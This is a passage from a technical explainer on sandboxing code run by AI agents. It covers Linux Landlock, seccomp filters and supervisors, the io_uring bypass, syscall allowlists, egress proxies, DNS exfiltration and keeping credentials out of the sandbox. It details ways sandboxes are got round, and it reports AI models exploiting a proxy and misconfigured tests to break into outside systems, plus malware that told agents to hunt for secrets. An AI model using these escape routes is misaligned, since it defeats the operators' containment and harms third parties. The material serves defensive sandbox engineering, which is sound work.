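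| 12 | After 7.2 | Administrator privileges and namespaces | Create new namespaces and use the privileges they give |

DNS lookups usually use UDP, a simpler network protocol than TCP. On a kernel older than 7.2, even if the launcher forbade every TCP connection, the script could still send the company's figures out in DNS queries, much as in the leaks from Amazon's and OpenAI's services. Before Linux 7.1, the script could also use a database's local socket if ordinary permissions allowed the connection, even when Landlock's rules gave the script no access to the socket's directory.

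Namespaces give containers their private views of the system. A process without administrator rights can often create a namespace in which it has those rights, which lets it reach kernel code it otherwise couldn't. Version 12 can forbid this, but the `no_new_privs` flag cannot, because the process gains the rights without starting a privileged program.

No version of Landlock can yet control `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, or `stat`, which reports a file's size and other details. The script could therefore use `stat` to find out that the keys exist and when they last changed, even though it couldn't read them.

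Salaün recommends that programs use whatever controls the kernel offers and skip the rest, so that users get some protection on any machine. This is sensible for an application guarding against its own bugs. It is riskier for an agent's sandbox, because an operator may believe that a rule is in force when the kernel is too old to support it. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock not to start on any kernel with a Landlock version below 6.

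### Passing the decision to a supervisor

Landlock cannot limit the script to one server, and a seccomp filter cannot read the destination. A third mechanism, seccomp user notification, lets a filter pass a call to a supervisor outside the sandbox. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the sequence. The kernel pauses the call and sends the supervisor the record that the filter received, along with the number of the calling thread. The supervisor can read the program's memory, so it can find the file name or destination behind a pointer. It then replies in one of two ways:

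- It can supply a result, and the original call never runs. The supervisor may have performed the operation itself first, and it can give the program the file or socket it opened.
- It can tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

Container managers use this to do things that a container has no permission to do, such as attaching a disk. The manager examines the request, attaches the disk itself and reports success to the program.

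The manual states that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". If the supervisor reads a destination, approves it and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the destination again from the program's memory. Another thread may have changed it by then, the same race that Watson exploited in 2007. The manual therefore advises supervisors to let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block a dangerous version of it.

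Even a supervisor that reads the memory only once can read the wrong data. The calling thread may end, and the kernel may reuse its ID for a thread in another process, so the supervisor reads that process's memory instead. A signal may also interrupt the call, and the program may then reuse the memory that held the argument. After each read, the supervisor must therefore confirm that the call is still waiting before it uses what it read.

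### Does Sandlock meet the warning?

Sandlock uses user notification to enforce a list of permitted network destinations, which sounds like the security policy that the manual rules out. When a program calls `connect`, Sandlock's supervisor takes these steps:

1. It obtains a duplicate of the program's socket, so that both refer to the same connection.
2. It copies the destination from the program's memory once, and confirms that the call is still waiting.
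3. It checks the copy against the list.
4. If the list includes the destination, it makes the connection itself, using the copy.

The original call never runs, so the kernel never reads the program's version of the destination. If the script changes the destination after the second step, the change has no effect. This removes the cause of the race, even if it conflicts with the manual's wording. It also resembles the other design that Watson considered, in which a trusted process performs the operation. In the manual's example program, the supervisor does this for names that begin with `/tmp/`, creating the directory itself.

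The approach works well for network destinations because a numeric address means the same thing when the supervisor checks it as when it connects. A file name may point to a different file after the check, because an attacker can redirect a symbolic link in the meantime. Wang and Zheng avoid this problem by leaving path rules to Landlock. However, when Sandlock captures a program's writes for later approval, the supervisor handles file operations and has to resolve names correctly itself.

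Starting a program is harder, because `execve` replaces the process that calls it and the supervisor can't do that from outside. Sandlock therefore has to tell the kernel to continue the call. It first freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding the arguments, then reads the arguments. If the freeze fails, it refuses the call. This protection depends on finding every process that shares the memory. If Sandlock missed one, the attacker could mislead the host application about which command was running, but Landlock and the filter would still restrict that command. So Sandlock satisfies the manual's condition for continuing a call, as long as nobody treats the inspected arguments as a security boundary.

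The supervisor also becomes a target. It runs outside the sandbox and handles data the attacker chose, so a bug in it could let the script act with the supervisor's permissions. Sandlock has far less code than the kernel, about 7,000 lines, but that code is new.

Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten cases that Wang and Zheng tested, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted server. None involved an attacker who tried to change an argument during a check. The argument that Sandlock is safe against such races therefore depends on its design, and it is convincing for `connect` but more fragile for `execve`.

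### Operations without their own system calls

Filters and supervisors of this kind both depend on programs making a system call for each operation. Programs can avoid these separate calls with io_uring, an interface added in Linux 5.1 to reduce overhead when reading and writing a lot of data. A program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program adds requests to one queue, and the kernel carries them out and puts the results in the other.

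A program needs `io_uring_setup` to create the queues, and usually calls `io_uring_enter` to submit requests, many of which can go in a single call. In one mode, a kernel thread polls the queue, so the program can submit requests without making a system call.

Programs can use io_uring requests to open files, create sockets, connect and send data. The kernel doesn't run the seccomp filter on each request, so a filter that blocks `openat` and `connect` does not stop a program from doing the same things through io_uring. A supervisor that relies on the filter to notify it of each `connect` would also miss these connections.

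The usual remedy is to block `io_uring_setup`. Docker's default profile blocks it because of io_uring's own flaws, but this also closes this way around the rest of the filter. The allowlist in the spreadsheet example blocks io_uring too, but a denylist written before 2019 would let it through.

Landlock and other LSMs still apply to files and sockets that a program opens through io_uring, because the kernel uses the same internal functions and checks as for ordinary system calls.

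### The same call for a report and a malicious script

When the spreadsheet script saves its results, it calls `write` with the number of an open file, the address of the data and the length. Those three values can be identical for a legitimate summary and a malicious script of the same length. Even if a filter could follow every pointer, it could not interpret the data it found.

An LSM such as Landlock can check which file the program is opening, which helps if the script tries to change something outside the output directory. But the agent has to be able to save the employee's reusable script in that directory, so Landlock would allow the harmful version as well as the harmless one.

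A supervisor could copy the data from each `write` and inspect it, but a program can spread a file's contents over many calls. It can also map a file into its memory with `mmap` and then change the file by changing that memory, which leaves no `write` call to inspect.

Whether the bytes are dangerous also depends on what the recipient does with them. A line of Python that deletes a directory is harmless in a report that someone only reads, but it deletes the directory if someone runs it. Wang and Zheng acknowledge the same limit in Sandlock's pipelines, where one sandboxed program passes data to another. Sandlock can deny the first program network access and keep private files from the second, but a compromised first program can still control what the second one reads.

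## How are the permitted calls chosen, and how much does filtering protect?

An allowlist has to include the system calls a program needs. Developers identify these by recording the program as it runs or by analysing its code, and some shorten the list once the program has started up.

### Recording the calls

The simplest method is to run the program under `strace`, a tool that prints every system call, and permit the calls it records. A recording covers only what the program did during that run. If no download fails while a developer records a script, the calls it makes to wait and retry may be missing from the list. Test suites exercise more of the program, but not all of it. In *SysComb*, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) recorded nine common servers, such as Nginx and PostgreSQL, with test suites whose coverage averaged 79.3%. Code in the remaining fifth could still make a call that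 the list omits.

A recording can also contain too many calls. `strace` starts before the program does, so it records calls that only load the program and its libraries. Rossi and colleagues start recording at the program's entry point instead, which gives shorter lists.

Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, watched seven developers with seccomp experience choose calls by hand. Each had an hour to sandbox a 115-line C program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open, logs the result, and renames the log when it grows too large. They then filled in a standard usability questionnaire and sketched their ideal sandbox.

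Six of them produced a working filter. All six wrote allowlists, but their lists for the same short program ranged from 9 to 27 calls.

| Mistake | Developers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting everything `strace` printed | 2 | The filter allowed 15 unneeded calls, including one that starts new programs |
| Forgetting the call that ends the program | 2 | The program could not exit properly after an error |
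| Recording before the program had renamed its log | 1 | The program failed after a few cycles |

The developer who missed the renaming had pasted the `strace` output into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. ChatGPT's first filter permitted every call by default, which the developer noticed. The developer took longer to find the missing call and needed a hint from the researchers. Today's models write much better code, but a model given only the same `strace` output would have no evidence that the program renames files.

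Only one of the seven people in Alhindi and Hallett's study limited argument values, and none rearranged the program to open its files and sockets before installing the filter. Some feared that a stricter filter would break when the program changed. Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to show how common any of these mistakes is. Still, all seven had experience and the program was tiny, so hand-written lists of permitted calls for large applications are probably no better.

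### Working out the calls from the program's code

A tool can instead examine a program without running it. In 2020, DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, in *sysfilter*, did this for compiled Linux programs in four steps:

1. The tool collects the program's binary file and the libraries it loads.
2. It maps which functions can call which others, starting from the points where execution begins.
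3. Some calls go through a pointer, so the target is unknown until the program runs. The tool assumes that such a call could reach any function whose address the code stores, then removes functions it can show to be unreachable.
4. In the functions that remain, it finds each instruction that makes a system call and works out which call number the program will use.

The third step makes the list too long rather than too short, so the filter shouldn't break the program. DeMarinis and colleagues filtered 411 binaries this way and ran about 38,500 tests on them, and every program passed.

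They also analysed 30,398 programs from the Debian distribution, typically in about 30 seconds each. Linux then had 347 system calls on 64-bit x86 processors. The median program could make 90 of them, and no program could make more than 215. All but one could make at least 40. This includes `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, because the code that loads its libraries needs those calls.

Later tools produce shorter lists. Across 557 Debian binaries, *B-Side* (2024) identified an average of 43 calls, while two earlier tools identified 95 and 271. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) analyses the binary first, then corrects the list by running the program.

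Choosing the permitted calls is harder for containers because one container may start many programs. In *Confine*, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020) ran each container to find which programs it started, then analysed those programs to build a single filter. A filter for a whole container permits every system call that any program inside it needs.

### Shortening the list after start-up

Servers often need powerful calls only at startup. A web server may start its worker processes in the first second and then answer requests for months without starting another program. *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, also from 2020, presents a tool that derives a second, stricter filter for the period when the server handles requests. A person has to identify the function where request handling begins, and the tool works out which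 calls the server can make from there on.

Function pointers caused most of the difficulty here too. In the Apache web server, the standard analysis found 136 possible targets for one pointer, but only seven were real. The researchers discarded many false targets by checking whether a function's arguments matched those in the call. With the stricter filter, four of the six servers they tested lost access to `execve`. Lighttpd and Redis kept it because of an option that is off by default.

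The original tool had to recompile the server from its source code, but *SYSPART* (2023) derives such filters from binaries. Both rely on seccomp, which can only tighten a policy, so the start-up filter must allow every call that the server will need later. SysComb avoids this by using eBPF, a newer version of BPF that lets an administrator attach small, checked programs to many points in the kernel. SysComb can switch to a different list in each phase, which reduced the start-up lists by an average of 35%. To stop an attacker from jumping to a phase with a more permissive list, it allows only the sequences of phases that it recorded earlier.

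### Code that does not exist yet

All of these methods start with a trusted program that someone can examine, but an agent may write its script seconds before running it. A developer could first record the calls the script makes, but if an attacker wrote the script, the attacker's calls would go on the allowlist. Binary analysis has the same problem, and DeMarinis and colleagues say they assume the program contains no malicious parts.

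The developer can analyse the Python interpreter in advance, but then the list of permitted calls has to cover whatever any script might do. In *Making (Only) the Right Calls*, Lei and Shue similarly criticise filters for PHP applications for permitting every call that any part of the application could make. Libraries such as pandas add to the list by loading compiled code as the script runs. In the Debian study, sysfilter could identify only about 37% of the libraries that programs requested this way, so a developer might have to name the rest. DeMarinis and colleagues recommend other tools for interpreters.

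Build tools are harder still because they start compilers, linkers and tests that inherit the filter, so it must permit every call that any of them needs. sysfilter can narrow the set of permitted calls as each program starts the next, but only if someone describes beforehand which programs start which.

Shortening the list after start-up suits the spreadsheet case better than a coding agent, whose phases are less predictable. The launcher in the worked example loads pandas before it installs the filter, so the script never gets the calls needed for loading libraries. With a coding agent, as Wang and Zheng point out, installing a package requires network access that the tests run afterwards should not have, and nobody knows in advance when the agent will switch from installing to testing. Sandlock's own filter is a denylist of calls that Landlock cannot control. This keeps unfamiliar programs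 working but has the weaknesses of any denylist.

Another solution is to choose a separate list of permitted calls for each language. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs programs that language models write as answers to programming-contest problems. Its sandbox permits 78 system calls for C and C++ and 312 for Python, and kills any program that makes any other call.

The Python list has 312 calls, which is most of the interface, since Linux 5.6 had 349. It is far longer than the list for any program in the Debian study. Contest answers mostly read input and print a result, so a carefully chosen list could probably be much shorter. It is hard to believe that a filter allowing so many calls keeps programs away from networking, process control and arbitrary files, as Fu and colleagues write. For Python, their other limits probably provide most of that protection. The sandbox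 gives each program a network namespace with no outside connections, makes the file system read-only except for the working directory, and runs the program as an ordinary user with caps on memory and processor time.

### How many known kernel flaws does a filter block?

Researchers usually measure protection by collecting published kernel flaws and checking whether a program's filter blocks the system calls that attackers need to reach them. The table combines results for six flaws. The second column comes from DeMarinis and colleagues' Debian study, and the last two columns come from Rossi and colleagues' tests on nine servers.

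| Call needed, and flaw | Debian programs that can still reach it | Servers protected by one fixed filter | Servers protected by a filter for handling requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `socket`, CVE-2015-8543 | 62.9% | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| `setsockopt`, CVE-2016-4997 | 57.1% | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| `execve`, CVE-2018-14634 | 55.2% | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| `keyctl`, CVE-2016-0728 | 9.3% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
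| `ptrace`, CVE-2019-13272 | 0.4% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| `bpf`, CVE-2016-2383 | 0.1% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Filters protect well against flaws reached through rare calls but poorly against those reached through common ones. In the Debian study, fewer than 1% of programs could still reach eight of the 23 flaws after filtering, but more than half could still reach ten others. Rossi and colleagues examined 45 flaws and found that a single fixed filter blocked 13 of them on all nine servers and 12 on none. Switching to a stricter filter for handling requests improved protection against 17 of the 45.

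The two 2020 studies by Ghavamnia and colleagues report larger totals. Confine's filters blocked access to 51 known flaws, and temporal specialization blocked access to 53 in at least one of its six servers. However, a simpler filter that only removed calls the server never makes also blocked 40 of those 53.

An agent that runs arbitrary Python will often need sockets and the ability to start programs, so its filter will tend not to block the flaws in the upper half of the table. Docker's default profile already blocks `keyctl`, so a custom filter adds no protection against the `keyctl` flaw in a default container. These studies also cover only flaws that someone has found and traced to particular calls.

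### Google's experience with io_uring

Google pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel, and by August 2022 it offered up to $133,000 (Google, 2023). In June 2023, Koczka (2023) announced in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that Google would restrict the io_uring interface in its products. According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*, 60% of the submissions had used io_uring, and Google had paid about $1 million for those. Google turned io_uring off in ChromeOS and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from using it.

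This is strong evidence for blocking `io_uring_setup`, which most scripts can do without. But the 60% doesn't measure io_uring's share of all kernel flaws, because researchers who want a reward look where they expect to find flaws quickly, such as in a large, new interface.

Administrators can now block io_uring more simply. Linux 6.6 added a setting that disables it for the whole machine, according to trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*. Red Hat Enterprise Linux has shipped with io_uring disabled since version 9.3, while Ubuntu leaves it on.

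Google also disabled io_uring on one of the systems that researchers attack in kernelCTF, its current reward programme. On version 6.6 of that system's kernel, it disabled the packet-filtering component nftables too. Researchers have continued to exploit other parts of the kernel. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a successful submission that exploited a flaw through packet sockets, which give programs access to raw network traffic. The flaw had been in Linux since 2005 and let an attacker escape from a container. The worked example's filter would have blocked this attack too.

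### Why the number of blocked calls says little

The study of temporal specialization shows that counting the calls a filter removes can be a misleading way to describe it, though developers often do so. The researchers assembled 1,726 variants of shellcode, the short programs that attackers run after taking over a server. They counted how many would fail under a filter that removes calls the server never makes, and how many more would fail once the stricter filter applied.

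| Server | Further calls removed after start-up | Shellcode blocked before | Shellcode blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 7 | 923 | 1,249 |
| Bind | 42 | 1,258 | 1,341 |

Removing seven calls from Nginx blocked about four times as many additional attacks as removing 42 from Bind. Nginx's seven included `execve` and `clone`, which attackers use to start programs and processes. Bind's first filter had already blocked `execve`.

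Attackers can also substitute one call for another, such as `accept4` for `accept`, and Ghavamnia and colleagues generated the shellcode variants this way. Where no single substitute exists, a combination of ordinary calls may achieve the same result. Without `execve`, attackers can't run `cat` to print a file, but their code can open the file, read it and write the contents to an existing connection. It can also load a malicious library with `open` and `mmap`. If file permissions are too loose, it can write a script into a directory where a scheduling service will find it and run it without any filter.

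Unlike someone who has just broken into a web server, the attacker in the spreadsheet case already has a Python interpreter and can write whatever they need in Python. Blocking `execve` still limits which kernel flaws they can reach, but it would hinder them less than the shellcode results imply.

Calls also differ in how much kernel code they reach. `getpid` does little more than return a number, while `socket` can lead to the code for dozens of network protocols, and in Copy Fail it led to the kernel's cryptography. Ghavamnia and colleagues traced published flaws through the kernel and found few in the code directly behind a blocked call. Many more were in deeper functions that only blocked calls could reach. If even one permitted call leads to the same function, an attacker can still reach the flaw. One of Rossi and colleagues' 45 flaws needed only `write`, and no filter blocked it on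 any server.

A better test would compare the kernel code that remains reachable and check whether the permitted calls are enough for the attacker's purpose.

### What a filter adds under each type of boundary

The value of a filter also depends on which kernel it protects.

| Boundary | What a filter on the script protects | What an attacker must still break after exploiting that |
|---|---|---|
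| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | Nothing |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The host's kernel, through the Sentry's restricted list of calls |
| Virtual machine | The guest kernel | The program that runs the virtual machine, or the host's kernel |

A filter on the script therefore matters most in an ordinary container.

Under gVisor, a separate filter enforces the Sentry's restricted list of calls. This filter is much easier to write than one for an agent's script because the Sentry is a fixed program whose developers can list its calls in advance, whatever code the agent writes. Adding a filter on the script would make the Sentry harder to attack, but the host would depend on that filter far less than it would in a container.

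Replacing the kernel has its own compatibility problems. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding tasks used to train agents. At first, 85.18% succeeded under gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. Some programs failed because gVisor lacked a system call, much as they would under a filter that was too strict. Others behaved differently, and one flaw made the terminal program `tmux` use almost an entire processor core while idle. After engineers fixed such problems, the success rate under gVisor rose to 86.91%. On one set of 89 terminal tasks, however, gVisor still failed two that ordinary containers completed. For a team with varied workloads, finding and fixing these problems once may be easier than maintaining a strict filter for every tool.

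Inside a virtual machine, a filter protects the guest kernel. If the machine runs a single script and holds nothing else of value, an attacker gains little by exploiting that kernel. The filter is more useful if the guest kernel also enforces other limits, such as firewall rules or the separation between two users' scripts, because an attacker who controls the kernel can remove those limits. The program that runs the virtual machine on the host can have its own filter. Like the Sentry, it is a fixed program, so developers can list the calls it makes.

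### What filtering costs

Rossi and colleagues measured how much time several mechanisms add by calling `getpid` a million times on a server with Linux 6.8. Because `getpid` does so little, nearly all the extra time comes from the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Average time per call |
|---|---|
| None | 166 nanoseconds |
| Seccomp filter | 217 nanoseconds |
| SysComb, returning errors for forbidden calls | 487 nanoseconds |
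| Seccomp user notification | 5,167 nanoseconds |
| `ptrace` | 12,019 nanoseconds |

A filter adds little overhead because the kernel makes the decision itself. Notification and `ptrace` are slow because the kernel has to switch to another process and back. Fu and colleagues' sandbox uses `ptrace`, but it still finished 8,234 contest problems in 902 seconds, compared with 1,006 for Firejail, a common Linux sandbox.

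Real programs spend only part of their time on system calls. In Rossi and colleagues' tests, seccomp increased 90th-percentile response time by about 0.1% for the web server Nginx and about 10% for Lighttpd, another web server. DeMarinis and colleagues found a larger effect on Nginx, whose throughput fell by up to 6% when the kernel compiled the filter into machine code and by up to 18% when the kernel interpreted it.

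Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Running the command `echo` took about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock added 5. Docker took about 44 times as long because it sets up a new container for each command. An agent that ran 20 short commands would wait about a tenth of a second with Sandlock and five seconds with Docker. The agent could avoid most of Docker's delay by reusing one container, but then an attacker's first command could affect later ones.

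The throughput test sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to the database Redis and took the median of five runs. Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it handled about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

The Redis test used Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel mostly enforces without the supervisor. Rules that name particular servers are slower, because the supervisor has to handle each message the program sends. In a separate test with small messages between two sandboxed programs, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay could slow a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database, but it hardly matters when an agent contacts a language model over the network, which Wang and Zheng estimate takes between 0.1 and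 10 seconds.

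## What limits network access, credentials and resources?

A system-call filter can stop a script from opening internet sockets, but some scripts need the internet. Suppose the script in the spreadsheet case has to download current exchange rates from one website. Landlock's port rules cannot restrict the script to that website, so operators usually use a program outside the sandbox to control which destinations it can reach.

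### Sending all traffic through a proxy

In the strongest common design, the sandbox has no network of its own. A proxy, which is a program that makes connections on another program's behalf, runs outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this design for Claude Code, where sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to the proxy. A download takes four steps:

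1. The script asks the proxy, through the socket, for a connection to `rates.example`.
2. The proxy compares that name with its list of permitted domains.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up the address and connects.
4. The proxy passes data between the script and the website.

The script can't contact the stranger's server directly because the sandbox has no route to any server. On a machine with an open network, a proxy wouldn't prevent direct connections, since hostile code could bypass it. The proxy also does the name lookups, so the sandbox doesn't need DNS. The example filter suits this design because it refuses internet sockets but allows local ones.

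Some programs don't support proxies. Sandlock's supervisor redirects a program's web connections to a local proxy, so the program needs no special settings.

When a command requests a domain that is not on the permitted list, Claude Code's proxy can ask the user. NVIDIA recommends asking about every such connection, without remembering earlier approvals, and keeping a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that users cannot override. But people stop reading approval requests when they get them constantly. Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly for that reason, and found that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A short list of permitted domains that covers ordinary work probably protects users better than frequent prompts.

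### What each kind of rule leaves open

A rule can describe a destination in more or less detail. The table shows four ways to permit the download of exchange rates.

| Rule | Example | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Port | TCP port 443 | Contact any server that accepts connections on that port |
| Address | 203.0.113.10, port 443 | Contact any website hosted at that address |
| Domain | `rates.example` | Use any page or account on that website |
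| HTTP method and path | `GET /latest` on `rates.example` | Hide data in the parts of the request that the rule does not fix |

Address rules are weak because large hosting companies serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to call OpenAI's service at its address may also be able to reach an attacker's site at the same address. In the release notes for Docker Sandboxes, its product for running coding agents in microVMs, Docker (2026) similarly acknowledges that blocking a site by name may not work if a permitted site shares its address.

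An attacker can get around domain rules with DNS rebinding, making a domain they own point to a harmless server during a check and to a machine on an internal network a moment later. To prevent this, Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address throughout. As a result, a long job may lose access to a website whose address changes, and Sandlock cannot support a rule such as "any subdomain of `example.com`", because it has no complete list of names to look up.

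A permitted domain can also host many users' accounts. Anyone can open an account on a code-hosting or file-sharing site, so a script allowed to reach that site can upload the company's figures to a stranger's account, using a password the stranger wrote into the script.

Rules about HTTP methods and paths are narrower. The HTTP method `GET` fetches a web page, but a `GET` request can also carry data in its headers or after a question mark in the address, so a strict proxy has to check those parts too. The proxy and the website may also read a path differently. Since version 0.53.0, Docker Sandboxes has ignored capitalization in paths, so a rule can't permit `/Rates` and refuse `/rates`, even if the website treats them as separate pages.

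### Traffic the proxy cannot read

Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts the method, path and contents of each request. A proxy that forwards this traffic without decrypting it can check the server's name but not what the script sends.

The server's name, which a program normally sends unencrypted in the first message of an HTTPS connection, is also becoming harder to see. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the widely used OpenSSL library added Encrypted Client Hello in April 2026. This feature encrypts the real name and leaves only enough in the open to reach the hosting company. An observer can tell that a user visited some site at Cloudflare, for example, but not which one. This protects privacy, but it also hides the destination from a proxy that relies on reading that first message.

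Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt the traffic. The operator makes programs in the sandbox trust a certificate authority that the proxy controls. The proxy can then pose as each website, read and check the request, and encrypt it again for the real site. Sandlock offers this as an option, and without it, HTTP rules don't apply to encrypted traffic. Some programs reject the proxy's certificates, however. The proxy also has to process whatever the attacker sends while handling users' secrets, so a bug in it could be serious. An operator might reasonably accept a domain rule alone for the exchange rates, but decryption makes more sense for a site where strangers can open accounts.

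### Lookups and other traffic that bypasses the list

A list of permitted websites only helps if it applies to every kind of traffic. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes checked web connections against its list but passed DNS queries for any name to the host. Amazon's and OpenAI's services had the same gap. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 as affected and 0.33.0 as the fix. Docker Sandboxes now applies the same policy to a sandbox's DNS lookups as to its connections.

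NVIDIA recommends sending DNS lookups only to trusted servers. This stops a script from querying an attacker's server directly, but a trusted server that doesn't know a name will forward the query to the server responsible for that domain, which the attacker may run. The trusted server therefore also has to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist.

### Permitted destinations lend their own reach

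People who write an allowlist tend to consider what data could leave through each entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also consider what each destination can connect to, because an attacker who takes over a permitted service gains its connections. OpenAI (2026) reports that in an incident it disclosed in July 2026, models in a security test exploited a flaw in a package proxy, the only service they could reach, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

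An attacker can sometimes get data out through an approved server without taking it over. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that researchers at the security company AIR did this with Vercel Sandbox, another product for running code in isolation. Code in the sandbox sent an approved server a specially made digital certificate, which caused that server to contact a second one that the researchers controlled. The sandbox's network filter detected only the connection to the approved server. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said in October that Vercel didn't yet know how it would fix this.

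GitLab suggests four measures for a package proxy, a server that fetches software packages for machines without internet access:

- Block the functions that a client doesn't need, such as administration and the renewal of access tokens.
- Let the proxy connect only to the package registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large uploads.
- Secure any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

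The second measure probably helps most, because it still works after an attacker has taken over the proxy, as long as something other than the proxy enforces it. It can't help with an outside website, because the operator doesn't control that site's connections. In the spreadsheet case, the company could avoid that problem by downloading the exchange rates itself once a day and putting the file in the sandbox's input directory, so that the script would need no network access.

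### Testing that the limit works

Operators can also wrongly believe that a sandbox is offline. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions for each exercise said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor the company that built the exercises knew about the error until July, although the earliest incident dates from January. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that had internet access, including the run involved in the January incident.

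Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to allow no outside connection except to the model's own service, keep the keys for that service outside the environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

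A useful test runs inside the sandbox and tries everything the policy forbids, such as connecting to an unlisted server, looking up an unlisted name and sending a `ping`. The operator should also check whether anything reached a server set up to receive the test traffic, because an error inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing left. A DNS query, for example, can deliver its data even if the lookup fails.

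Operators should test a sandbox's network limits at installation and again after restarts and updates. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a flaw in which Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses, when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A sandbox that passed its test at installation could therefore have sent data to any server after a restart.

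### Background services on the same machine

Some of the most powerful services that sandboxed code can try to reach are on the host itself. Docker, for example, runs as a background service with administrator rights because it has to attach disks and set up networks for containers. Other programs send it commands through a local socket. A program that can use that socket effectively has administrator access to the host, because it can have Docker use those rights to create a new container with the host's files attached.

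In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported that agents in several coding tools, including Cursor and Gemini CLI, could escape their sandboxes this way. One vendor replied that its product denies access to local sockets unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already explained the risk. Both replies may be fair about who is responsible, but a developer who allows the socket so an agent can build containers may not realise how much else it permits.

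A seccomp filter can't distinguish a connection to Docker's socket from a connection to the proxy's socket, so the usual remedy is to keep Docker's socket out of the sandbox.

An operator could instead let the agent use Docker and check each command it sends. Docker supports this through authorization plugins, but Hackaday describes a flaw, CVE-2026-34040, that let attackers bypass some of them. If a request was too large, Docker gave the plugin an empty request to check and could then carry out the original. The flaw came from the fix for a similar bug in 2024. An agent that has to build containers is safer with a second copy of Docker inside its own virtual machine, which Docker Sandboxes supports, because administrator rights there don't extend to the host.

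Access to less privileged services can also be a risk. Databases on a developer's machine often accept local connections without a password. Many cloud machines can request temporary access keys from a service at a fixed internal address, and a script that reaches that service can use whatever permissions the machine has.

### Keeping credentials outside

In August 2025, attackers published a malicious version of Nx, a popular build tool. An article on the Japanese technology site @IT, *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, explains that its installation script looked for AI agents on the developer's machine and told them to search for files containing secrets. The script then uploaded the results to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts, which were already signed in. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 repositories. A rule that allowed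 connections to GitHub would not have prevented the upload.

A script can't leak a key that never enters the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes keeps keys out by using its proxy on the host. The agent receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. When it sends an HTTPS request to a service that needs the key, the proxy inserts the real one and forwards the request. If the exchange-rate website required a key, the stranger's script could leak only the placeholder.

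The website might still send the key back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches the response for user-defined secrets and masks any copies it finds, including those in several common encodings. Docker warns that the proxy can miss a secret that the website has split or otherwise altered.

Code in a sandbox can steal keys from memory even if they are never stored in files. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw in which the company's tools passed a user's access key to a process inside the sandbox. Daytona's standard image let any user become administrator without a password, so code in the sandbox could read the key from that process's memory. Daytona fixed the flaw on the day a researcher reported it. Keys also commonly leak through environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts. Until July 2026, remote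 sessions in Docker Sandboxes copied variables that held keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub into the sandbox by default, according to Docker's release notes (2026).

### Limiting what a credential can do

The script can still use a key it can't read. If the proxy adds the key to every request to the exchange-rate website, the stranger's script can make thousands of requests at the company's expense. Docker also lets sandboxed code use SSH keys, which developers use to sign in to servers and sign their work. The keys stay on the host, but code in the sandbox can request signatures while it runs, so it could publish code under the user's name.

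Operators can reduce the damage by using credentials that have few permissions and expire quickly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends both. In the spreadsheet case, a token might permit reading one table of exchange rates for ten minutes. Expiry helps if an attacker steals the token to use later. It does little against a script that copies the whole table in two seconds, so narrow permissions matter more while the script runs.

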